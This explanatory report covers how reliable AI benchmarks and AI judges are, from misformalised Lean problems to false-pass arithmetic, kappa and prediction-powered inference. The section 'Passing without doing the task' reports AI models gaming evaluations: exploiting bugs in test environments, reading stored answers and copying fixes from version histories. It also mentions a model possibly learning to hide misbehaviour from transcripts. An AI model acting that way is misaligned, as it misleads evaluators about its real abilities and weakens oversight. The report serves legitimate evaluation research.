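This matters for FrontierMath Erdős, which takes most of its statements from Google DeepMind's library. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on that library, its maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations. Browning and colleagues counted 511 such fixes by October 2026, perhaps because they counted differently or later. The maintainers find many of these errors by having AI provers try to prove or disprove everything in the library. When they inspect the results, they mostly find a badly stated problem rather than a discovery. *h1* (2026),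 which presents an AI prover, lists eight statements from the library that the prover proved, two of which the prover's developers had to repair first. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it was still looking for more expert reviewers for the 18 statements that did not come from the library.

Mathematicians sometimes disagree about what the intended problem was. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, to settle Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe the result as a trivial proof of a weaker statement than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* gives a more favorable account, in which the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but Aristotle's proof never used it. Lean cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what Erdős meant. The intended version of Problem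 728 was easier to establish. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle on 4 January 2026, it was unclear whether the proof settled that version. By the next day, participants in a web forum had identified the intended version, and Barreto returned to AI for an argument that covered it.

Misformalisations can raise a score, because a statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the real problem, or lower it, because a false statement cannot be proved. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that a human review of miniF2F, a popular benchmark of 488 competition-style problems, found 16 that were unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements from four benchmarks. Two AI provers had solved none of the original statements, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two.

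### What false passes do to a score

A *false pass* is a wrong output that a test accepts. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are right, and all 60 pass. If 10% of the wrong solutions pass too, that adds four, so 60 of the 64 passes are right, or 94%. If half of the wrong solutions pass, that adds 20, and only 60 of the 80 passes are right, or 75%. In general, if a share p of the solutions is right and a share f of the wrong ones pass, then

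share of passes that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This assumes that every right solution passes.

The same test is less trustworthy on harder tasks, including those at the edge of what an AI system can do, because more of the solutions are wrong. If only ten of the 100 solutions are right, a test with a 10% false-pass rate passes those ten and nine wrong ones, so 53% of the passes are right.

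Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. If each wrong program has a 10% chance of passing and their errors are unrelated, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty wrong programs will pass. A programmer who asks a model for twenty programs and keeps one that passes therefore needs stricter tests than one who asks for a single program.

A score can also be right when many of the test verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject six of the right solutions and accept six of the wrong ones. The model still scores 60%, its true success rate, although the tests misjudged 12 solutions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that such opposite errors can partly cancel in formal mathematics benchmarks.

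### Passing without doing the task

The false-pass rate depends on the system being tested as well as on the test, although the calculation treats it as fixed. When developers use tests to train a model, the model gets the same reward for exploiting a gap in the test as for solving the task. A test that worked well for one model may therefore let through far more wrong answers from the next.

METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate depended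 almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day. The two larger estimates are therefore extrapolations. METR measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and estimates the task length at which it reaches 50%. When runs in which the model cheated count as successes, it rarely fails even the longest tasks, so the estimated 50% point is far longer than any task METR tested.

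Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. METR's usual rule, which counts them as failures, makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work the model delivers, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

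METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of the best competing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A system can exploit a measure without doing anything that looks like cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated process that kept rewriting an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the list of grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings in it, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the process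 kept the rewrite.

In the same project, AI agents got a perfect score by reading stored answers, although their real success rate was 68%. In the calculation above, this is the case where every wrong answer passes. Wahi is one engineer reporting on his own systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so his report shows that such failures happen but not how often.

Models can also pass tests by reproducing solutions they have memorized. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then prompted three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce some of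 the original fixes or problem texts. Passing this way breaks no rule, but the model may not be able to fix bugs it has not seen before.

Some models copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from the projects' version histories, which led the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

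Even the proof checker Lean once had a bug that could make a proof appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

Adding more tests can catch some of the errors that a lenient test misses. *Formal Conjectures* checks its definitions by including simple statements that everybody knows are true. If a faulty definition of "prime" counted 4 as prime, a statement that 4 is not prime would expose it. Such checks and other supporting statements make up more than a third of the library. But test writers can test only for errors they have thought of, and in SWE-bench Verified some of the extra requirements were the problem. More tests of behaviour also would not have satisfied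 the maintainers who objected to the style of the code.

Hidden tests stop a system from writing code that handles only the cases it can see. SWE-bench hides its tests, and so did some of METR's tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol still obtained information about them in at least one case. Evaluators therefore also have to secure the environment. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. This prevents copying, but a model can still reproduce a fix it learned in training. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, which means few outsiders could have noticed a wrong answer.

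In formal mathematics, evaluators can agree on the statement before anyone tries to prove it. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean proof that OpenAI released for the Navier-Stokes problem used a statement already in DeepMind's library, with only technical changes. OpenAI therefore could not have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, but the statement could still have been wrong from the start.

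AI models can help with that, as the Annals audit showed, but they also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems whose errors people had already identified. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a human reviewer would read about four warnings for each real error.

AI reviewers can also miss errors in their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory with AI, in which three false statements passed several rounds of self-checking. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples.

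Wahi also uses "canary cases", which no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A canary case detects only the kinds of cheating that would let a system pass it.

A transcript records what a system did on the way to its answer, so reading it can show how the system passed. OpenAI learned from transcripts that GPT-5.2 was remembering release notes. But readers can catch only what appears in the transcript. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, and says it could be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Training a model to remove suspicious reasoning from its transcripts would make this more likely, so METR approves of OpenAI's policy against such training.

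Even if evaluators catch every case of cheating, they learn only that those runs do not count. To find out whether the model could have done the tasks honestly, they have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

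## How reliable is an AI model as a grader?

An AI judge can grade work that no test can check, such as an essay or a marketing plan, and it can explain its verdict. But the verdict may be wrong even if the explanation sounds convincing, so people have to test the judge before they rely on it, usually by comparing its verdicts with human graders' verdicts.

### What the judge receives and returns

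An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats.

In pointwise evaluation, the judge receives a question and one answer, and returns a score. The MT-Bench benchmark has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10, and a model's result was the average of its 160 scores. GPT-4's own answers averaged 8.99, while those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, averaged 6.39.

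In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and returns "A", "B" or "tie". In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers to a request for three examples of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. The first answer gave "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while the second explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 chose the second. Comparison can pick up differences too small to change a score, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 4,950 for a hundred.

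The third format adds a reference answer. This helps with mathematics, where GPT-4 sometimes accepted a mistake in a problem it could solve on its own. The reference can be the judge's own solution if it can solve the problem, but otherwise it must come from someone who can. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as the reference, it accepted a wrong answer in only 3 of 20.

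### What 85% agreement means

To find out whether GPT-4 could replace human graders, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Those figures exclude comparisons in which either grader called a tie, leaving about 64% of the total for GPT-4 and the humans. GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it picked different winners when the order of the two answers was swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other (66% versus 63%), but it disagreed with them in about a third of cases.

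The agreement rate also depends on how close in quality the compared models are. It was about 70% for similar models and nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, to GPT-4, so many comparisons were easy. A developer choosing between two similar models can expect a rate closer to 70%.

Some agreement is also luck. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

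κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement rate, and p_e is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and an AI judge read the same 100 customer-service replies, and each accepts 90 and rejects 10. They both accept 84 of the replies and both reject 4, so they agree on 88%. But a judge that accepted 90% of the replies at random would agree with the person on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, on average. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If both graders had accepted half of the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

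A judge that accepted every reply without reading it would agree with the person on 90% of them, slightly more than the judge that read them, but its kappa would be 0. Wahi's broken judge, which gave every piece of code the same rating, would also have a kappa of 0.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine providers. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred. They also used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with labels for which answer is correct, and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. These are the results for seven of the judges:

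| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on RewardBench | JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 37% |
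| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 20% |

All 21 judges had a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench the range was 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Someone who chose a judge by its MT-Bench result could therefore pick one that is poor at recognising correct answers.

Disagreement between the human labelers probably explains the narrow range of judge scores on MT-Bench. If chance agreement is one in three, the 63% agreement between humans in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and GPT-4's 66% to about 0.49. The best judge of 2026 reached 0.51. This comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the data differently, but it suggests that a judge can predict one person's preference hardly any better than another person can. Better judges can score higher on JudgeBench because its labels do not depend on taste.

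On MT-Bench, the agreement rates in the study are 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but part of it probably arises because their agreement rate excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them, although the paper does not say so. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement rate was 84.9%. With chance agreement at one in three, the figure they use, this rate would give a kappa of 0.77, well above the reported 0.51. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 67%, close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023 with ties included.

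A second study, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), supports this reading. It counts ties in the agreement rate and reports 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549 for its best judge on MT-Bench, roughly what the formula predicts. If Norman and colleagues' kappa includes ties, about half of their gap comes from the ties and half from chance. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but the agreement rate and kappa should cover the same comparisons.

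They also switched off or limited extended reasoning in the models that have it, so that all the judges worked under similar conditions. Some of these models might do better without that restriction.

### Position

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be unreliable. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. When Norman and colleagues repeated each MT-Bench comparison several times, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect. But when the two answers swapped places, it changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree.

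Most judges were more sensitive to position on the harder benchmark. For the 17 judges given this test, the average share of changed verdicts rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing about 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench.

A test of position bias is closer to how people use AI judges when the two answers differ. Soumik instead gave five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, two copies of the same answer, so they only had to recognize that the texts were identical and declare a tie. He found almost no position bias and concludes that it is now negligible. But according to Zheng and colleagues, judges could already do this in 2023, yet GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts on 35% of pairs when the answers were similar but not identical.

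An evaluator can randomise the order of the answers, so that neither system benefits overall, or ask for each verdict in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. The second method can discard correct verdicts. Soumik tried it on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's agreement with the labels fell from 73% to 62%, because every inconsistent verdict became a tie, which always counted as wrong.

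### Style

Soumik also gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting like headings and bullet points. He scored each judge by the share of cases in which it chose the formatted version minus the share in which it chose the plain one, so a judge with no preference would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

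Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people is a small sample, but the gap is large for most of the judges. When two systems are close in quality, one could win just by using more bullet points.

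### Why studies disagree about length

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges reward padding. They took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

Recent results conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length, while Soumik found clear effects in several models. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges but little in most of the more capable ones. The three teams gave the judges different material:

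| Study | What the judge compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Ordinary MT-Bench answers of different lengths | Almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) for all 21 judges |
| Soumik | An answer and a version about 2.8 times as long with no new facts | Three of five judges preferred the longer version, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the shorter |
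| Xu and colleagues | Lists of true and false statements, with or without empty but authoritative-sounding clauses | Five cheap judges favoured the elaborate versions, while most frontier judges were nearly indifferent |

The first disagreement must come from the studies' methods rather than their choice of models, because all five of Soumik's judges were also in Norman and colleagues' study. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' study, but in Soumik's it had a bias of +0.44, on the same kind of scale as the style scores. In ordinary answers, length is mixed up with quality. A longer answer may win because it is more complete or lose because it rambles, so a correlation near zero does not show how the judge would choose between two equally good answers of different lengths. Soumik's test isolates length better, though a model wrote the longer versions, and human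 padding may have a different effect.

Whether a judge rewards extra text also depends on the kind of text. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer in every one of Xu and colleagues' pairs with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. A judge may therefore pass a test that uses crude padding and still reward phrases that sound informative but add no content.

Their evidence on the most capable judges is limited. They estimate that, if the order of the answers had no effect, Llama-3.1-8B would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 51%. But the Opus figure and the small effect they found for Gemini 2.5 Pro both come from a single set of 30 answers, and Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred longer answers.

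If an AI judge keeps choosing a long answer over a short one, the long answer may be better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may be biased toward length. Xu and colleagues prove that both explanations fit any set of verdicts equally well if each answer appears in only one version, so collecting more verdicts doesn't show which is right. A statistical correction for length therefore has to assume something about how length and quality are related. On a set of news summaries in which the longer ones tended to be better, the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43% when Xu and colleagues' correction was applied.

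Evaluators can solve this by showing the judge the same content at two lengths, so that quality cannot explain the preference. They can also check a correction against a few trusted comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ten were enough to avoid applying a harmful correction, but evaluators often needed more to recognise a useful one.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

How well a model grades can depend on its prompt. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the MT-Bench labels 58.0% of the time with a minimal prompt and 65.2% when the prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The same change raised GPT-4o's agreement only from 65.0% to 65.4%. A prompt with five scoring criteria left Claude's result on LLMBar unchanged but lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 58.5%. Evaluators therefore have to test the prompt and the model together.

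Replacing the judge model can have equally uneven effects. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons with human labels, the largest Qwen3 did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%). No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it on any of the study's four datasets.

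Better judges were still biased by the order of the answers. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the latest MiniMax model, M2.7, changed 14.7%. So if a system's score rises after its developers upgrade the judge, the system itself may not have improved.

The judge can also change without anyone choosing a new one. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes alter a model without renaming it. They ran all their tests within five weeks, so their results do not show how large this *judge drift* is. Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge to affect pointwise scores more than pairwise verdicts, because a new judge can grade every answer more strictly and still prefer the same ones.

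### Grading professional work

Most of these benchmarks consist of chatbot answers or problems with known solutions. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Sovrano AI, built *EuroExec*, a benchmark of 413 business problems that experts wrote from cases in their own careers, and also tested an AI judge on these problems. Two experts graded six models' answers to each problem. They ranked the answers, scored them from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and checked them against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Grading all six answers to one problem took about five hours.

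DeepSeek V4-Pro then did the same grading. The researchers chose a judge that was not one of the six models because judges tend to favour their own outputs (*self-preference*). They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Two experts' rankings of the same answers had an average tau of 0.34. The judge's rankings had a tau of 0.47 with those of individual experts, so the judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other.

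The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. The experts gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.14 out of 5, and the judge gave it 4.54. The experts gave the weakest, Mistral Large, 3.04, and the judge gave it 2.72. The difference between a judge's average score for a system and the system's true average is called *judge bias*. If the experts' averages are right, the bias was +0.40 for the best model and −0.32 for the weakest. Bias matters when a score has a pass mark. Arnal and colleagues count an answer as a solution only if its average is at least 3, and Mistral Large's overall average is above 3 with the experts and below it with the judge.

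Arnal and colleagues' data show that a judge can be good at ranking answers and bad at scoring them, though they tested only one judge. They argue that the judge's exaggerated scores produced its high correlation with the experts, and that the correlation is therefore misleading. This explanation is doubtful because Kendall's tau depends on the order of the answers and ignores the distances between their scores. A judge that was less erratic than a single expert would produce the same high correlation.

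A judge has more room to improve in fields where people agree more with each other. On PandaLM, Yang, Hou and Yang found a kappa of 0.92 among humans and 0.75 for the best judge. On a set of 200 technical-support answers, kappa was 0.56 among humans and 0.62 for the best judge. A kappa of 0.62 would therefore be a poor result on the first task but a good one on the second.

### Whether the human labels are right

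All of these comparisons treat the human label as the standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question this in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences, where a measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If human judgments aren't valid, agreeing with them doesn't show that an AI judge is valid. They argue that researchers have often collected these human judgments carelessly, with vague criteria and instructions.

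Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a set of news summaries that researchers often use to test AI judges. The original graders rated fluency, the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later papers that tested AI judges on the same data. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but described one star to the judge as "disfluency", which usually refers to a speech problem. The third gave no definition. Each paper compared its judge's scores with the human scores, although the judge and the humans had done different tasks.

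AI judges can respond to superficial cues even on tasks where mistakes matter a lot, such as screening chatbot conversations for harmful content. In one study of judges used for this task, adding an apology could make a judge classify harmful text as harmless. A judge might therefore do well on typical examples and still fail when someone is trying to fool it.

The objection to human labels is harder to answer for fluency or helpfulness than for mathematics. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, Norman and colleagues found that the two best judges agreed with the labels about 96% of the time. This is good evidence that those judges can recognise correct answers to problems of that difficulty. It doesn't show how well they grade essays or business plans, for which no such labels exist.

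### What to measure before trusting a judge

A published score for a judge comes from someone else's task and prompt, so users should collect labels for their own. At least two people should grade the same items independently, because their agreement shows how well a judge could reasonably do. An agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 100 labelled items and about 3.5 with 400. Users choosing between two judges of similar quality need the larger sample.

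Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa along with the agreement rate, swapping the positions of the answers, and repeating each judgment at least three times. They also suggest using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. They would not call a judge reliable if its choices depart from an even split between the two positions by 10 percentage points or more, even if its repeated judgments agree almost perfectly.

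Their list leaves out some of the problems in the other studies. Users can test whether style and length affect the judge's scores by giving it the same content in different forms. They can look for bias by comparing the judge's average score for each system with the human average, since a single agreement rate for all systems can hide it. It also helps to keep a fixed set of graded answers and rerun the judge on it whenever the prompt or model changes, and occasionally even when nothing seems to have changed.

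The software around the judge needs checking too. Yang, Hou and Yang ran an experiment in which two judges debated before giving a verdict, and some pairs became much more accurate. But when the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. It did not count how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

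How reliable an AI judge needs to be depends on the decision it is used for. If 15% of its verdicts change when the order of the two answers is swapped, randomising the order over thousands of questions may still give a fair ranking of two systems. The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding whether one particular answer is safe to send to a customer.

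## Can a model grade another model that is better than itself?

A developer who can choose any judge would normally pick the most capable model available, since a judge should be more capable than the model it grades. Huyen points out that this leaves the strongest model without an eligible judge. The only AI judges left for it are weaker models and the model itself. The developer also needs some other way to find out which model is strongest before using it as a judge.

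### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a weaker judge can put better models in exactly the wrong order. Take 100 yes-or-no questions and a judge that gets 80 of them right. There is no answer key, so the judge's own answers serve as one. Three models all get the same 80 right, plus some of the 20 that the judge gets wrong:

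| Model | Right answers | Answers that match the judge's | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 right and 15 wrong | 95 |
| B | 90 | 80 right and 10 wrong | 90 |
| C | 100 | 80 right and none wrong | 80 |

If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. The judge therefore gives model A credit for the 15 mistakes they share, while model C loses 20 marks on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

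More answer options make the effect smaller. If each question had four options and two wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the scores would be about 85, 83 and 80, still in reversed order.

The proof assumes that the better models are right wherever the judge is right. According to earlier research cited by Dorner and colleagues, real models behave roughly, but not exactly, this way. They tried the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, the ranking was heavily scrambled but not fully reversed.

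A human answer key with mistakes in it, like the fraud analysts' labels, can reverse a ranking in the same way.

A judge's error rate matters less than whether the models it grades share its errors. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time on MMLU but erred at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. On yes-or-no questions, such a judge would give models A, B and C scores of 57, 58 and 60 on average. These scores rank the models correctly, but the differences are small, so the evaluator needs many questions to detect them.

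### What an agreement rate guarantees

GPT-4 reached 85% agreement with human graders on MT-Bench, but that level of agreement guarantees very little about whether a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time gives 15 wrong verdicts in every 100, and those errors can all favour one model or all count against it.

Suppose one model gives 60 right answers and the judge also accepts 15 of its wrong ones, for a score of 75. Another model gives 85 right answers and the judge rejects 15 of them, for a score of 70. The second model is better by 25 points but gets the lower score. In the worst case, the judge raises one model's score by 15 points and lowers the other's by 15, so the order is certain only when the true scores are more than 30 points apart.

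The margin is always twice the judge's error rate, so to be sure of ranking two models that differ by 2 points, a common gap between leading models, an evaluator would need a judge that is right more than 99% of the time on each model.

This is a worst case, and real judges usually do better. The EuroExec judge, for example, exaggerated the gaps between models but kept their order. An evaluator still needs some true labels to tell which kind of bias a judge has.

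### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

If an evaluator has to collect some true labels anyway, she can use them to correct the judge. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines a few hard-to-get labels with many easily produced predictions, which here are the judge's verdicts.

Say a judge grades 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 91%. Experts grade another 200 answers, drawn at random, and accept 82%. The judge accepts 90% of those same 200, so it is 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 91 − 8, or 83%. In general,

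estimate = average judge score on the large set + average of (true score − judge score) on the labelled set

The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is. But the evaluator has to repeat the labelling for each model, because the judge may overrate one and underrate another.

A very poor judge adds more noise than information. The usual remedy is to give the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = T + λ × (J₁ − J₂)

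T is the experts' average on the labelled answers (82%), J₁ is the judge's average on the large set (91%) and J₂ is the judge's average on the labelled set (90%). With λ = 1 the estimate is the same as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The judge scored the 200 labelled answers slightly lower than the large set, so the experts probably drew a slightly unlucky sample, and their 82% should go up a little.

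The best weight also shows how much work the judge can save. Suppose the large set is so large that J₁ has practically no random error. With n labels, the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) is

(V − 2λC + λ²W) / n

where V is the variance of the true scores, W is the variance of the judge's scores, and C is their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This is smallest when λ = C/W, and its value is then (V − C²/W) / n. The correlation r between the two kinds of score satisfies r² = C²/(VW), so the variance equals (V/n) × (1 − r²). Without the judge it would be V/n. The judge therefore makes n labels as useful as n/(1 − r²) labels:

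saving = 1 / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels are as useful as 133 would be without the judge. With a correlation of 0.7, they are as useful as 196, and with 0.9, about 530. Running the judge on a million more answers wouldn't increase these numbers, because the formula already assumes unlimited verdicts.

### Why the saving stops at two

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that the saving cannot exceed two when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. The proof needs these conditions:

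1. The true score and the judge's score are both either 0 or 1.
2. Experts label a random sample of the answers.
3. The estimate is unbiased.
4. The method uses only the scores and ignores what the questions say.
5. The judge agrees with the truth at least half of the time, but no more often than the model is right.

If the first four conditions hold, no method is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. r² is at most one half when the fifth condition also holds.

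An example helps to explain why. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and a judge agrees with the truth on 90, so the judge makes ten mistakes. The value of its verdicts depends on which ten:

| The judge's ten mistakes | Wrong answers it catches | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten right answers | 10 of 10 | 1.80 |
| It rejects five right answers and accepts five wrong ones | 5 of 10 | 1.25 |
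| It accepts ten wrong answers | 0 of 10 | 1.00 (none) |

The judge in the top row catches every error, but half of the answers it rejects are right. The judge in the bottom row accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information. The best case gets closer to two as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, and is 1.98 when the model and judge are both 99% accurate.

The judge from the 100 yes-or-no questions is worse than most of these. For model B, which is right on 90, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores is slightly negative, and the saving is 1.01. Dorner and colleagues show that the saving on yes-or-no questions can never exceed 1.125 when the model is right on every question the judge gets right.

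They also extend the limit to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes at least a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce it by up to a factor of four. For a tenfold reduction, the judge would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

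### What happened on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the correlations for models from 2023 and 2024 to see how much judges save in practice. On MMLU, the saving stayed below a factor of two and was often much smaller, except for Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the judges grading it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the saving stayed below a factor of two even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

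Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 405B scored each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. This raised the saving for every model, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. The saving for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, remained below two. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference. When Claude graded the weaker GPT-4, the saving exceeded two in only six subjects.

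In the MMLU experiments, though, the judge answers each question itself without reading the other model's answer, and its own answer serves as the key. Judging is therefore as hard as answering, so these results can't show what happens when judging is easier.

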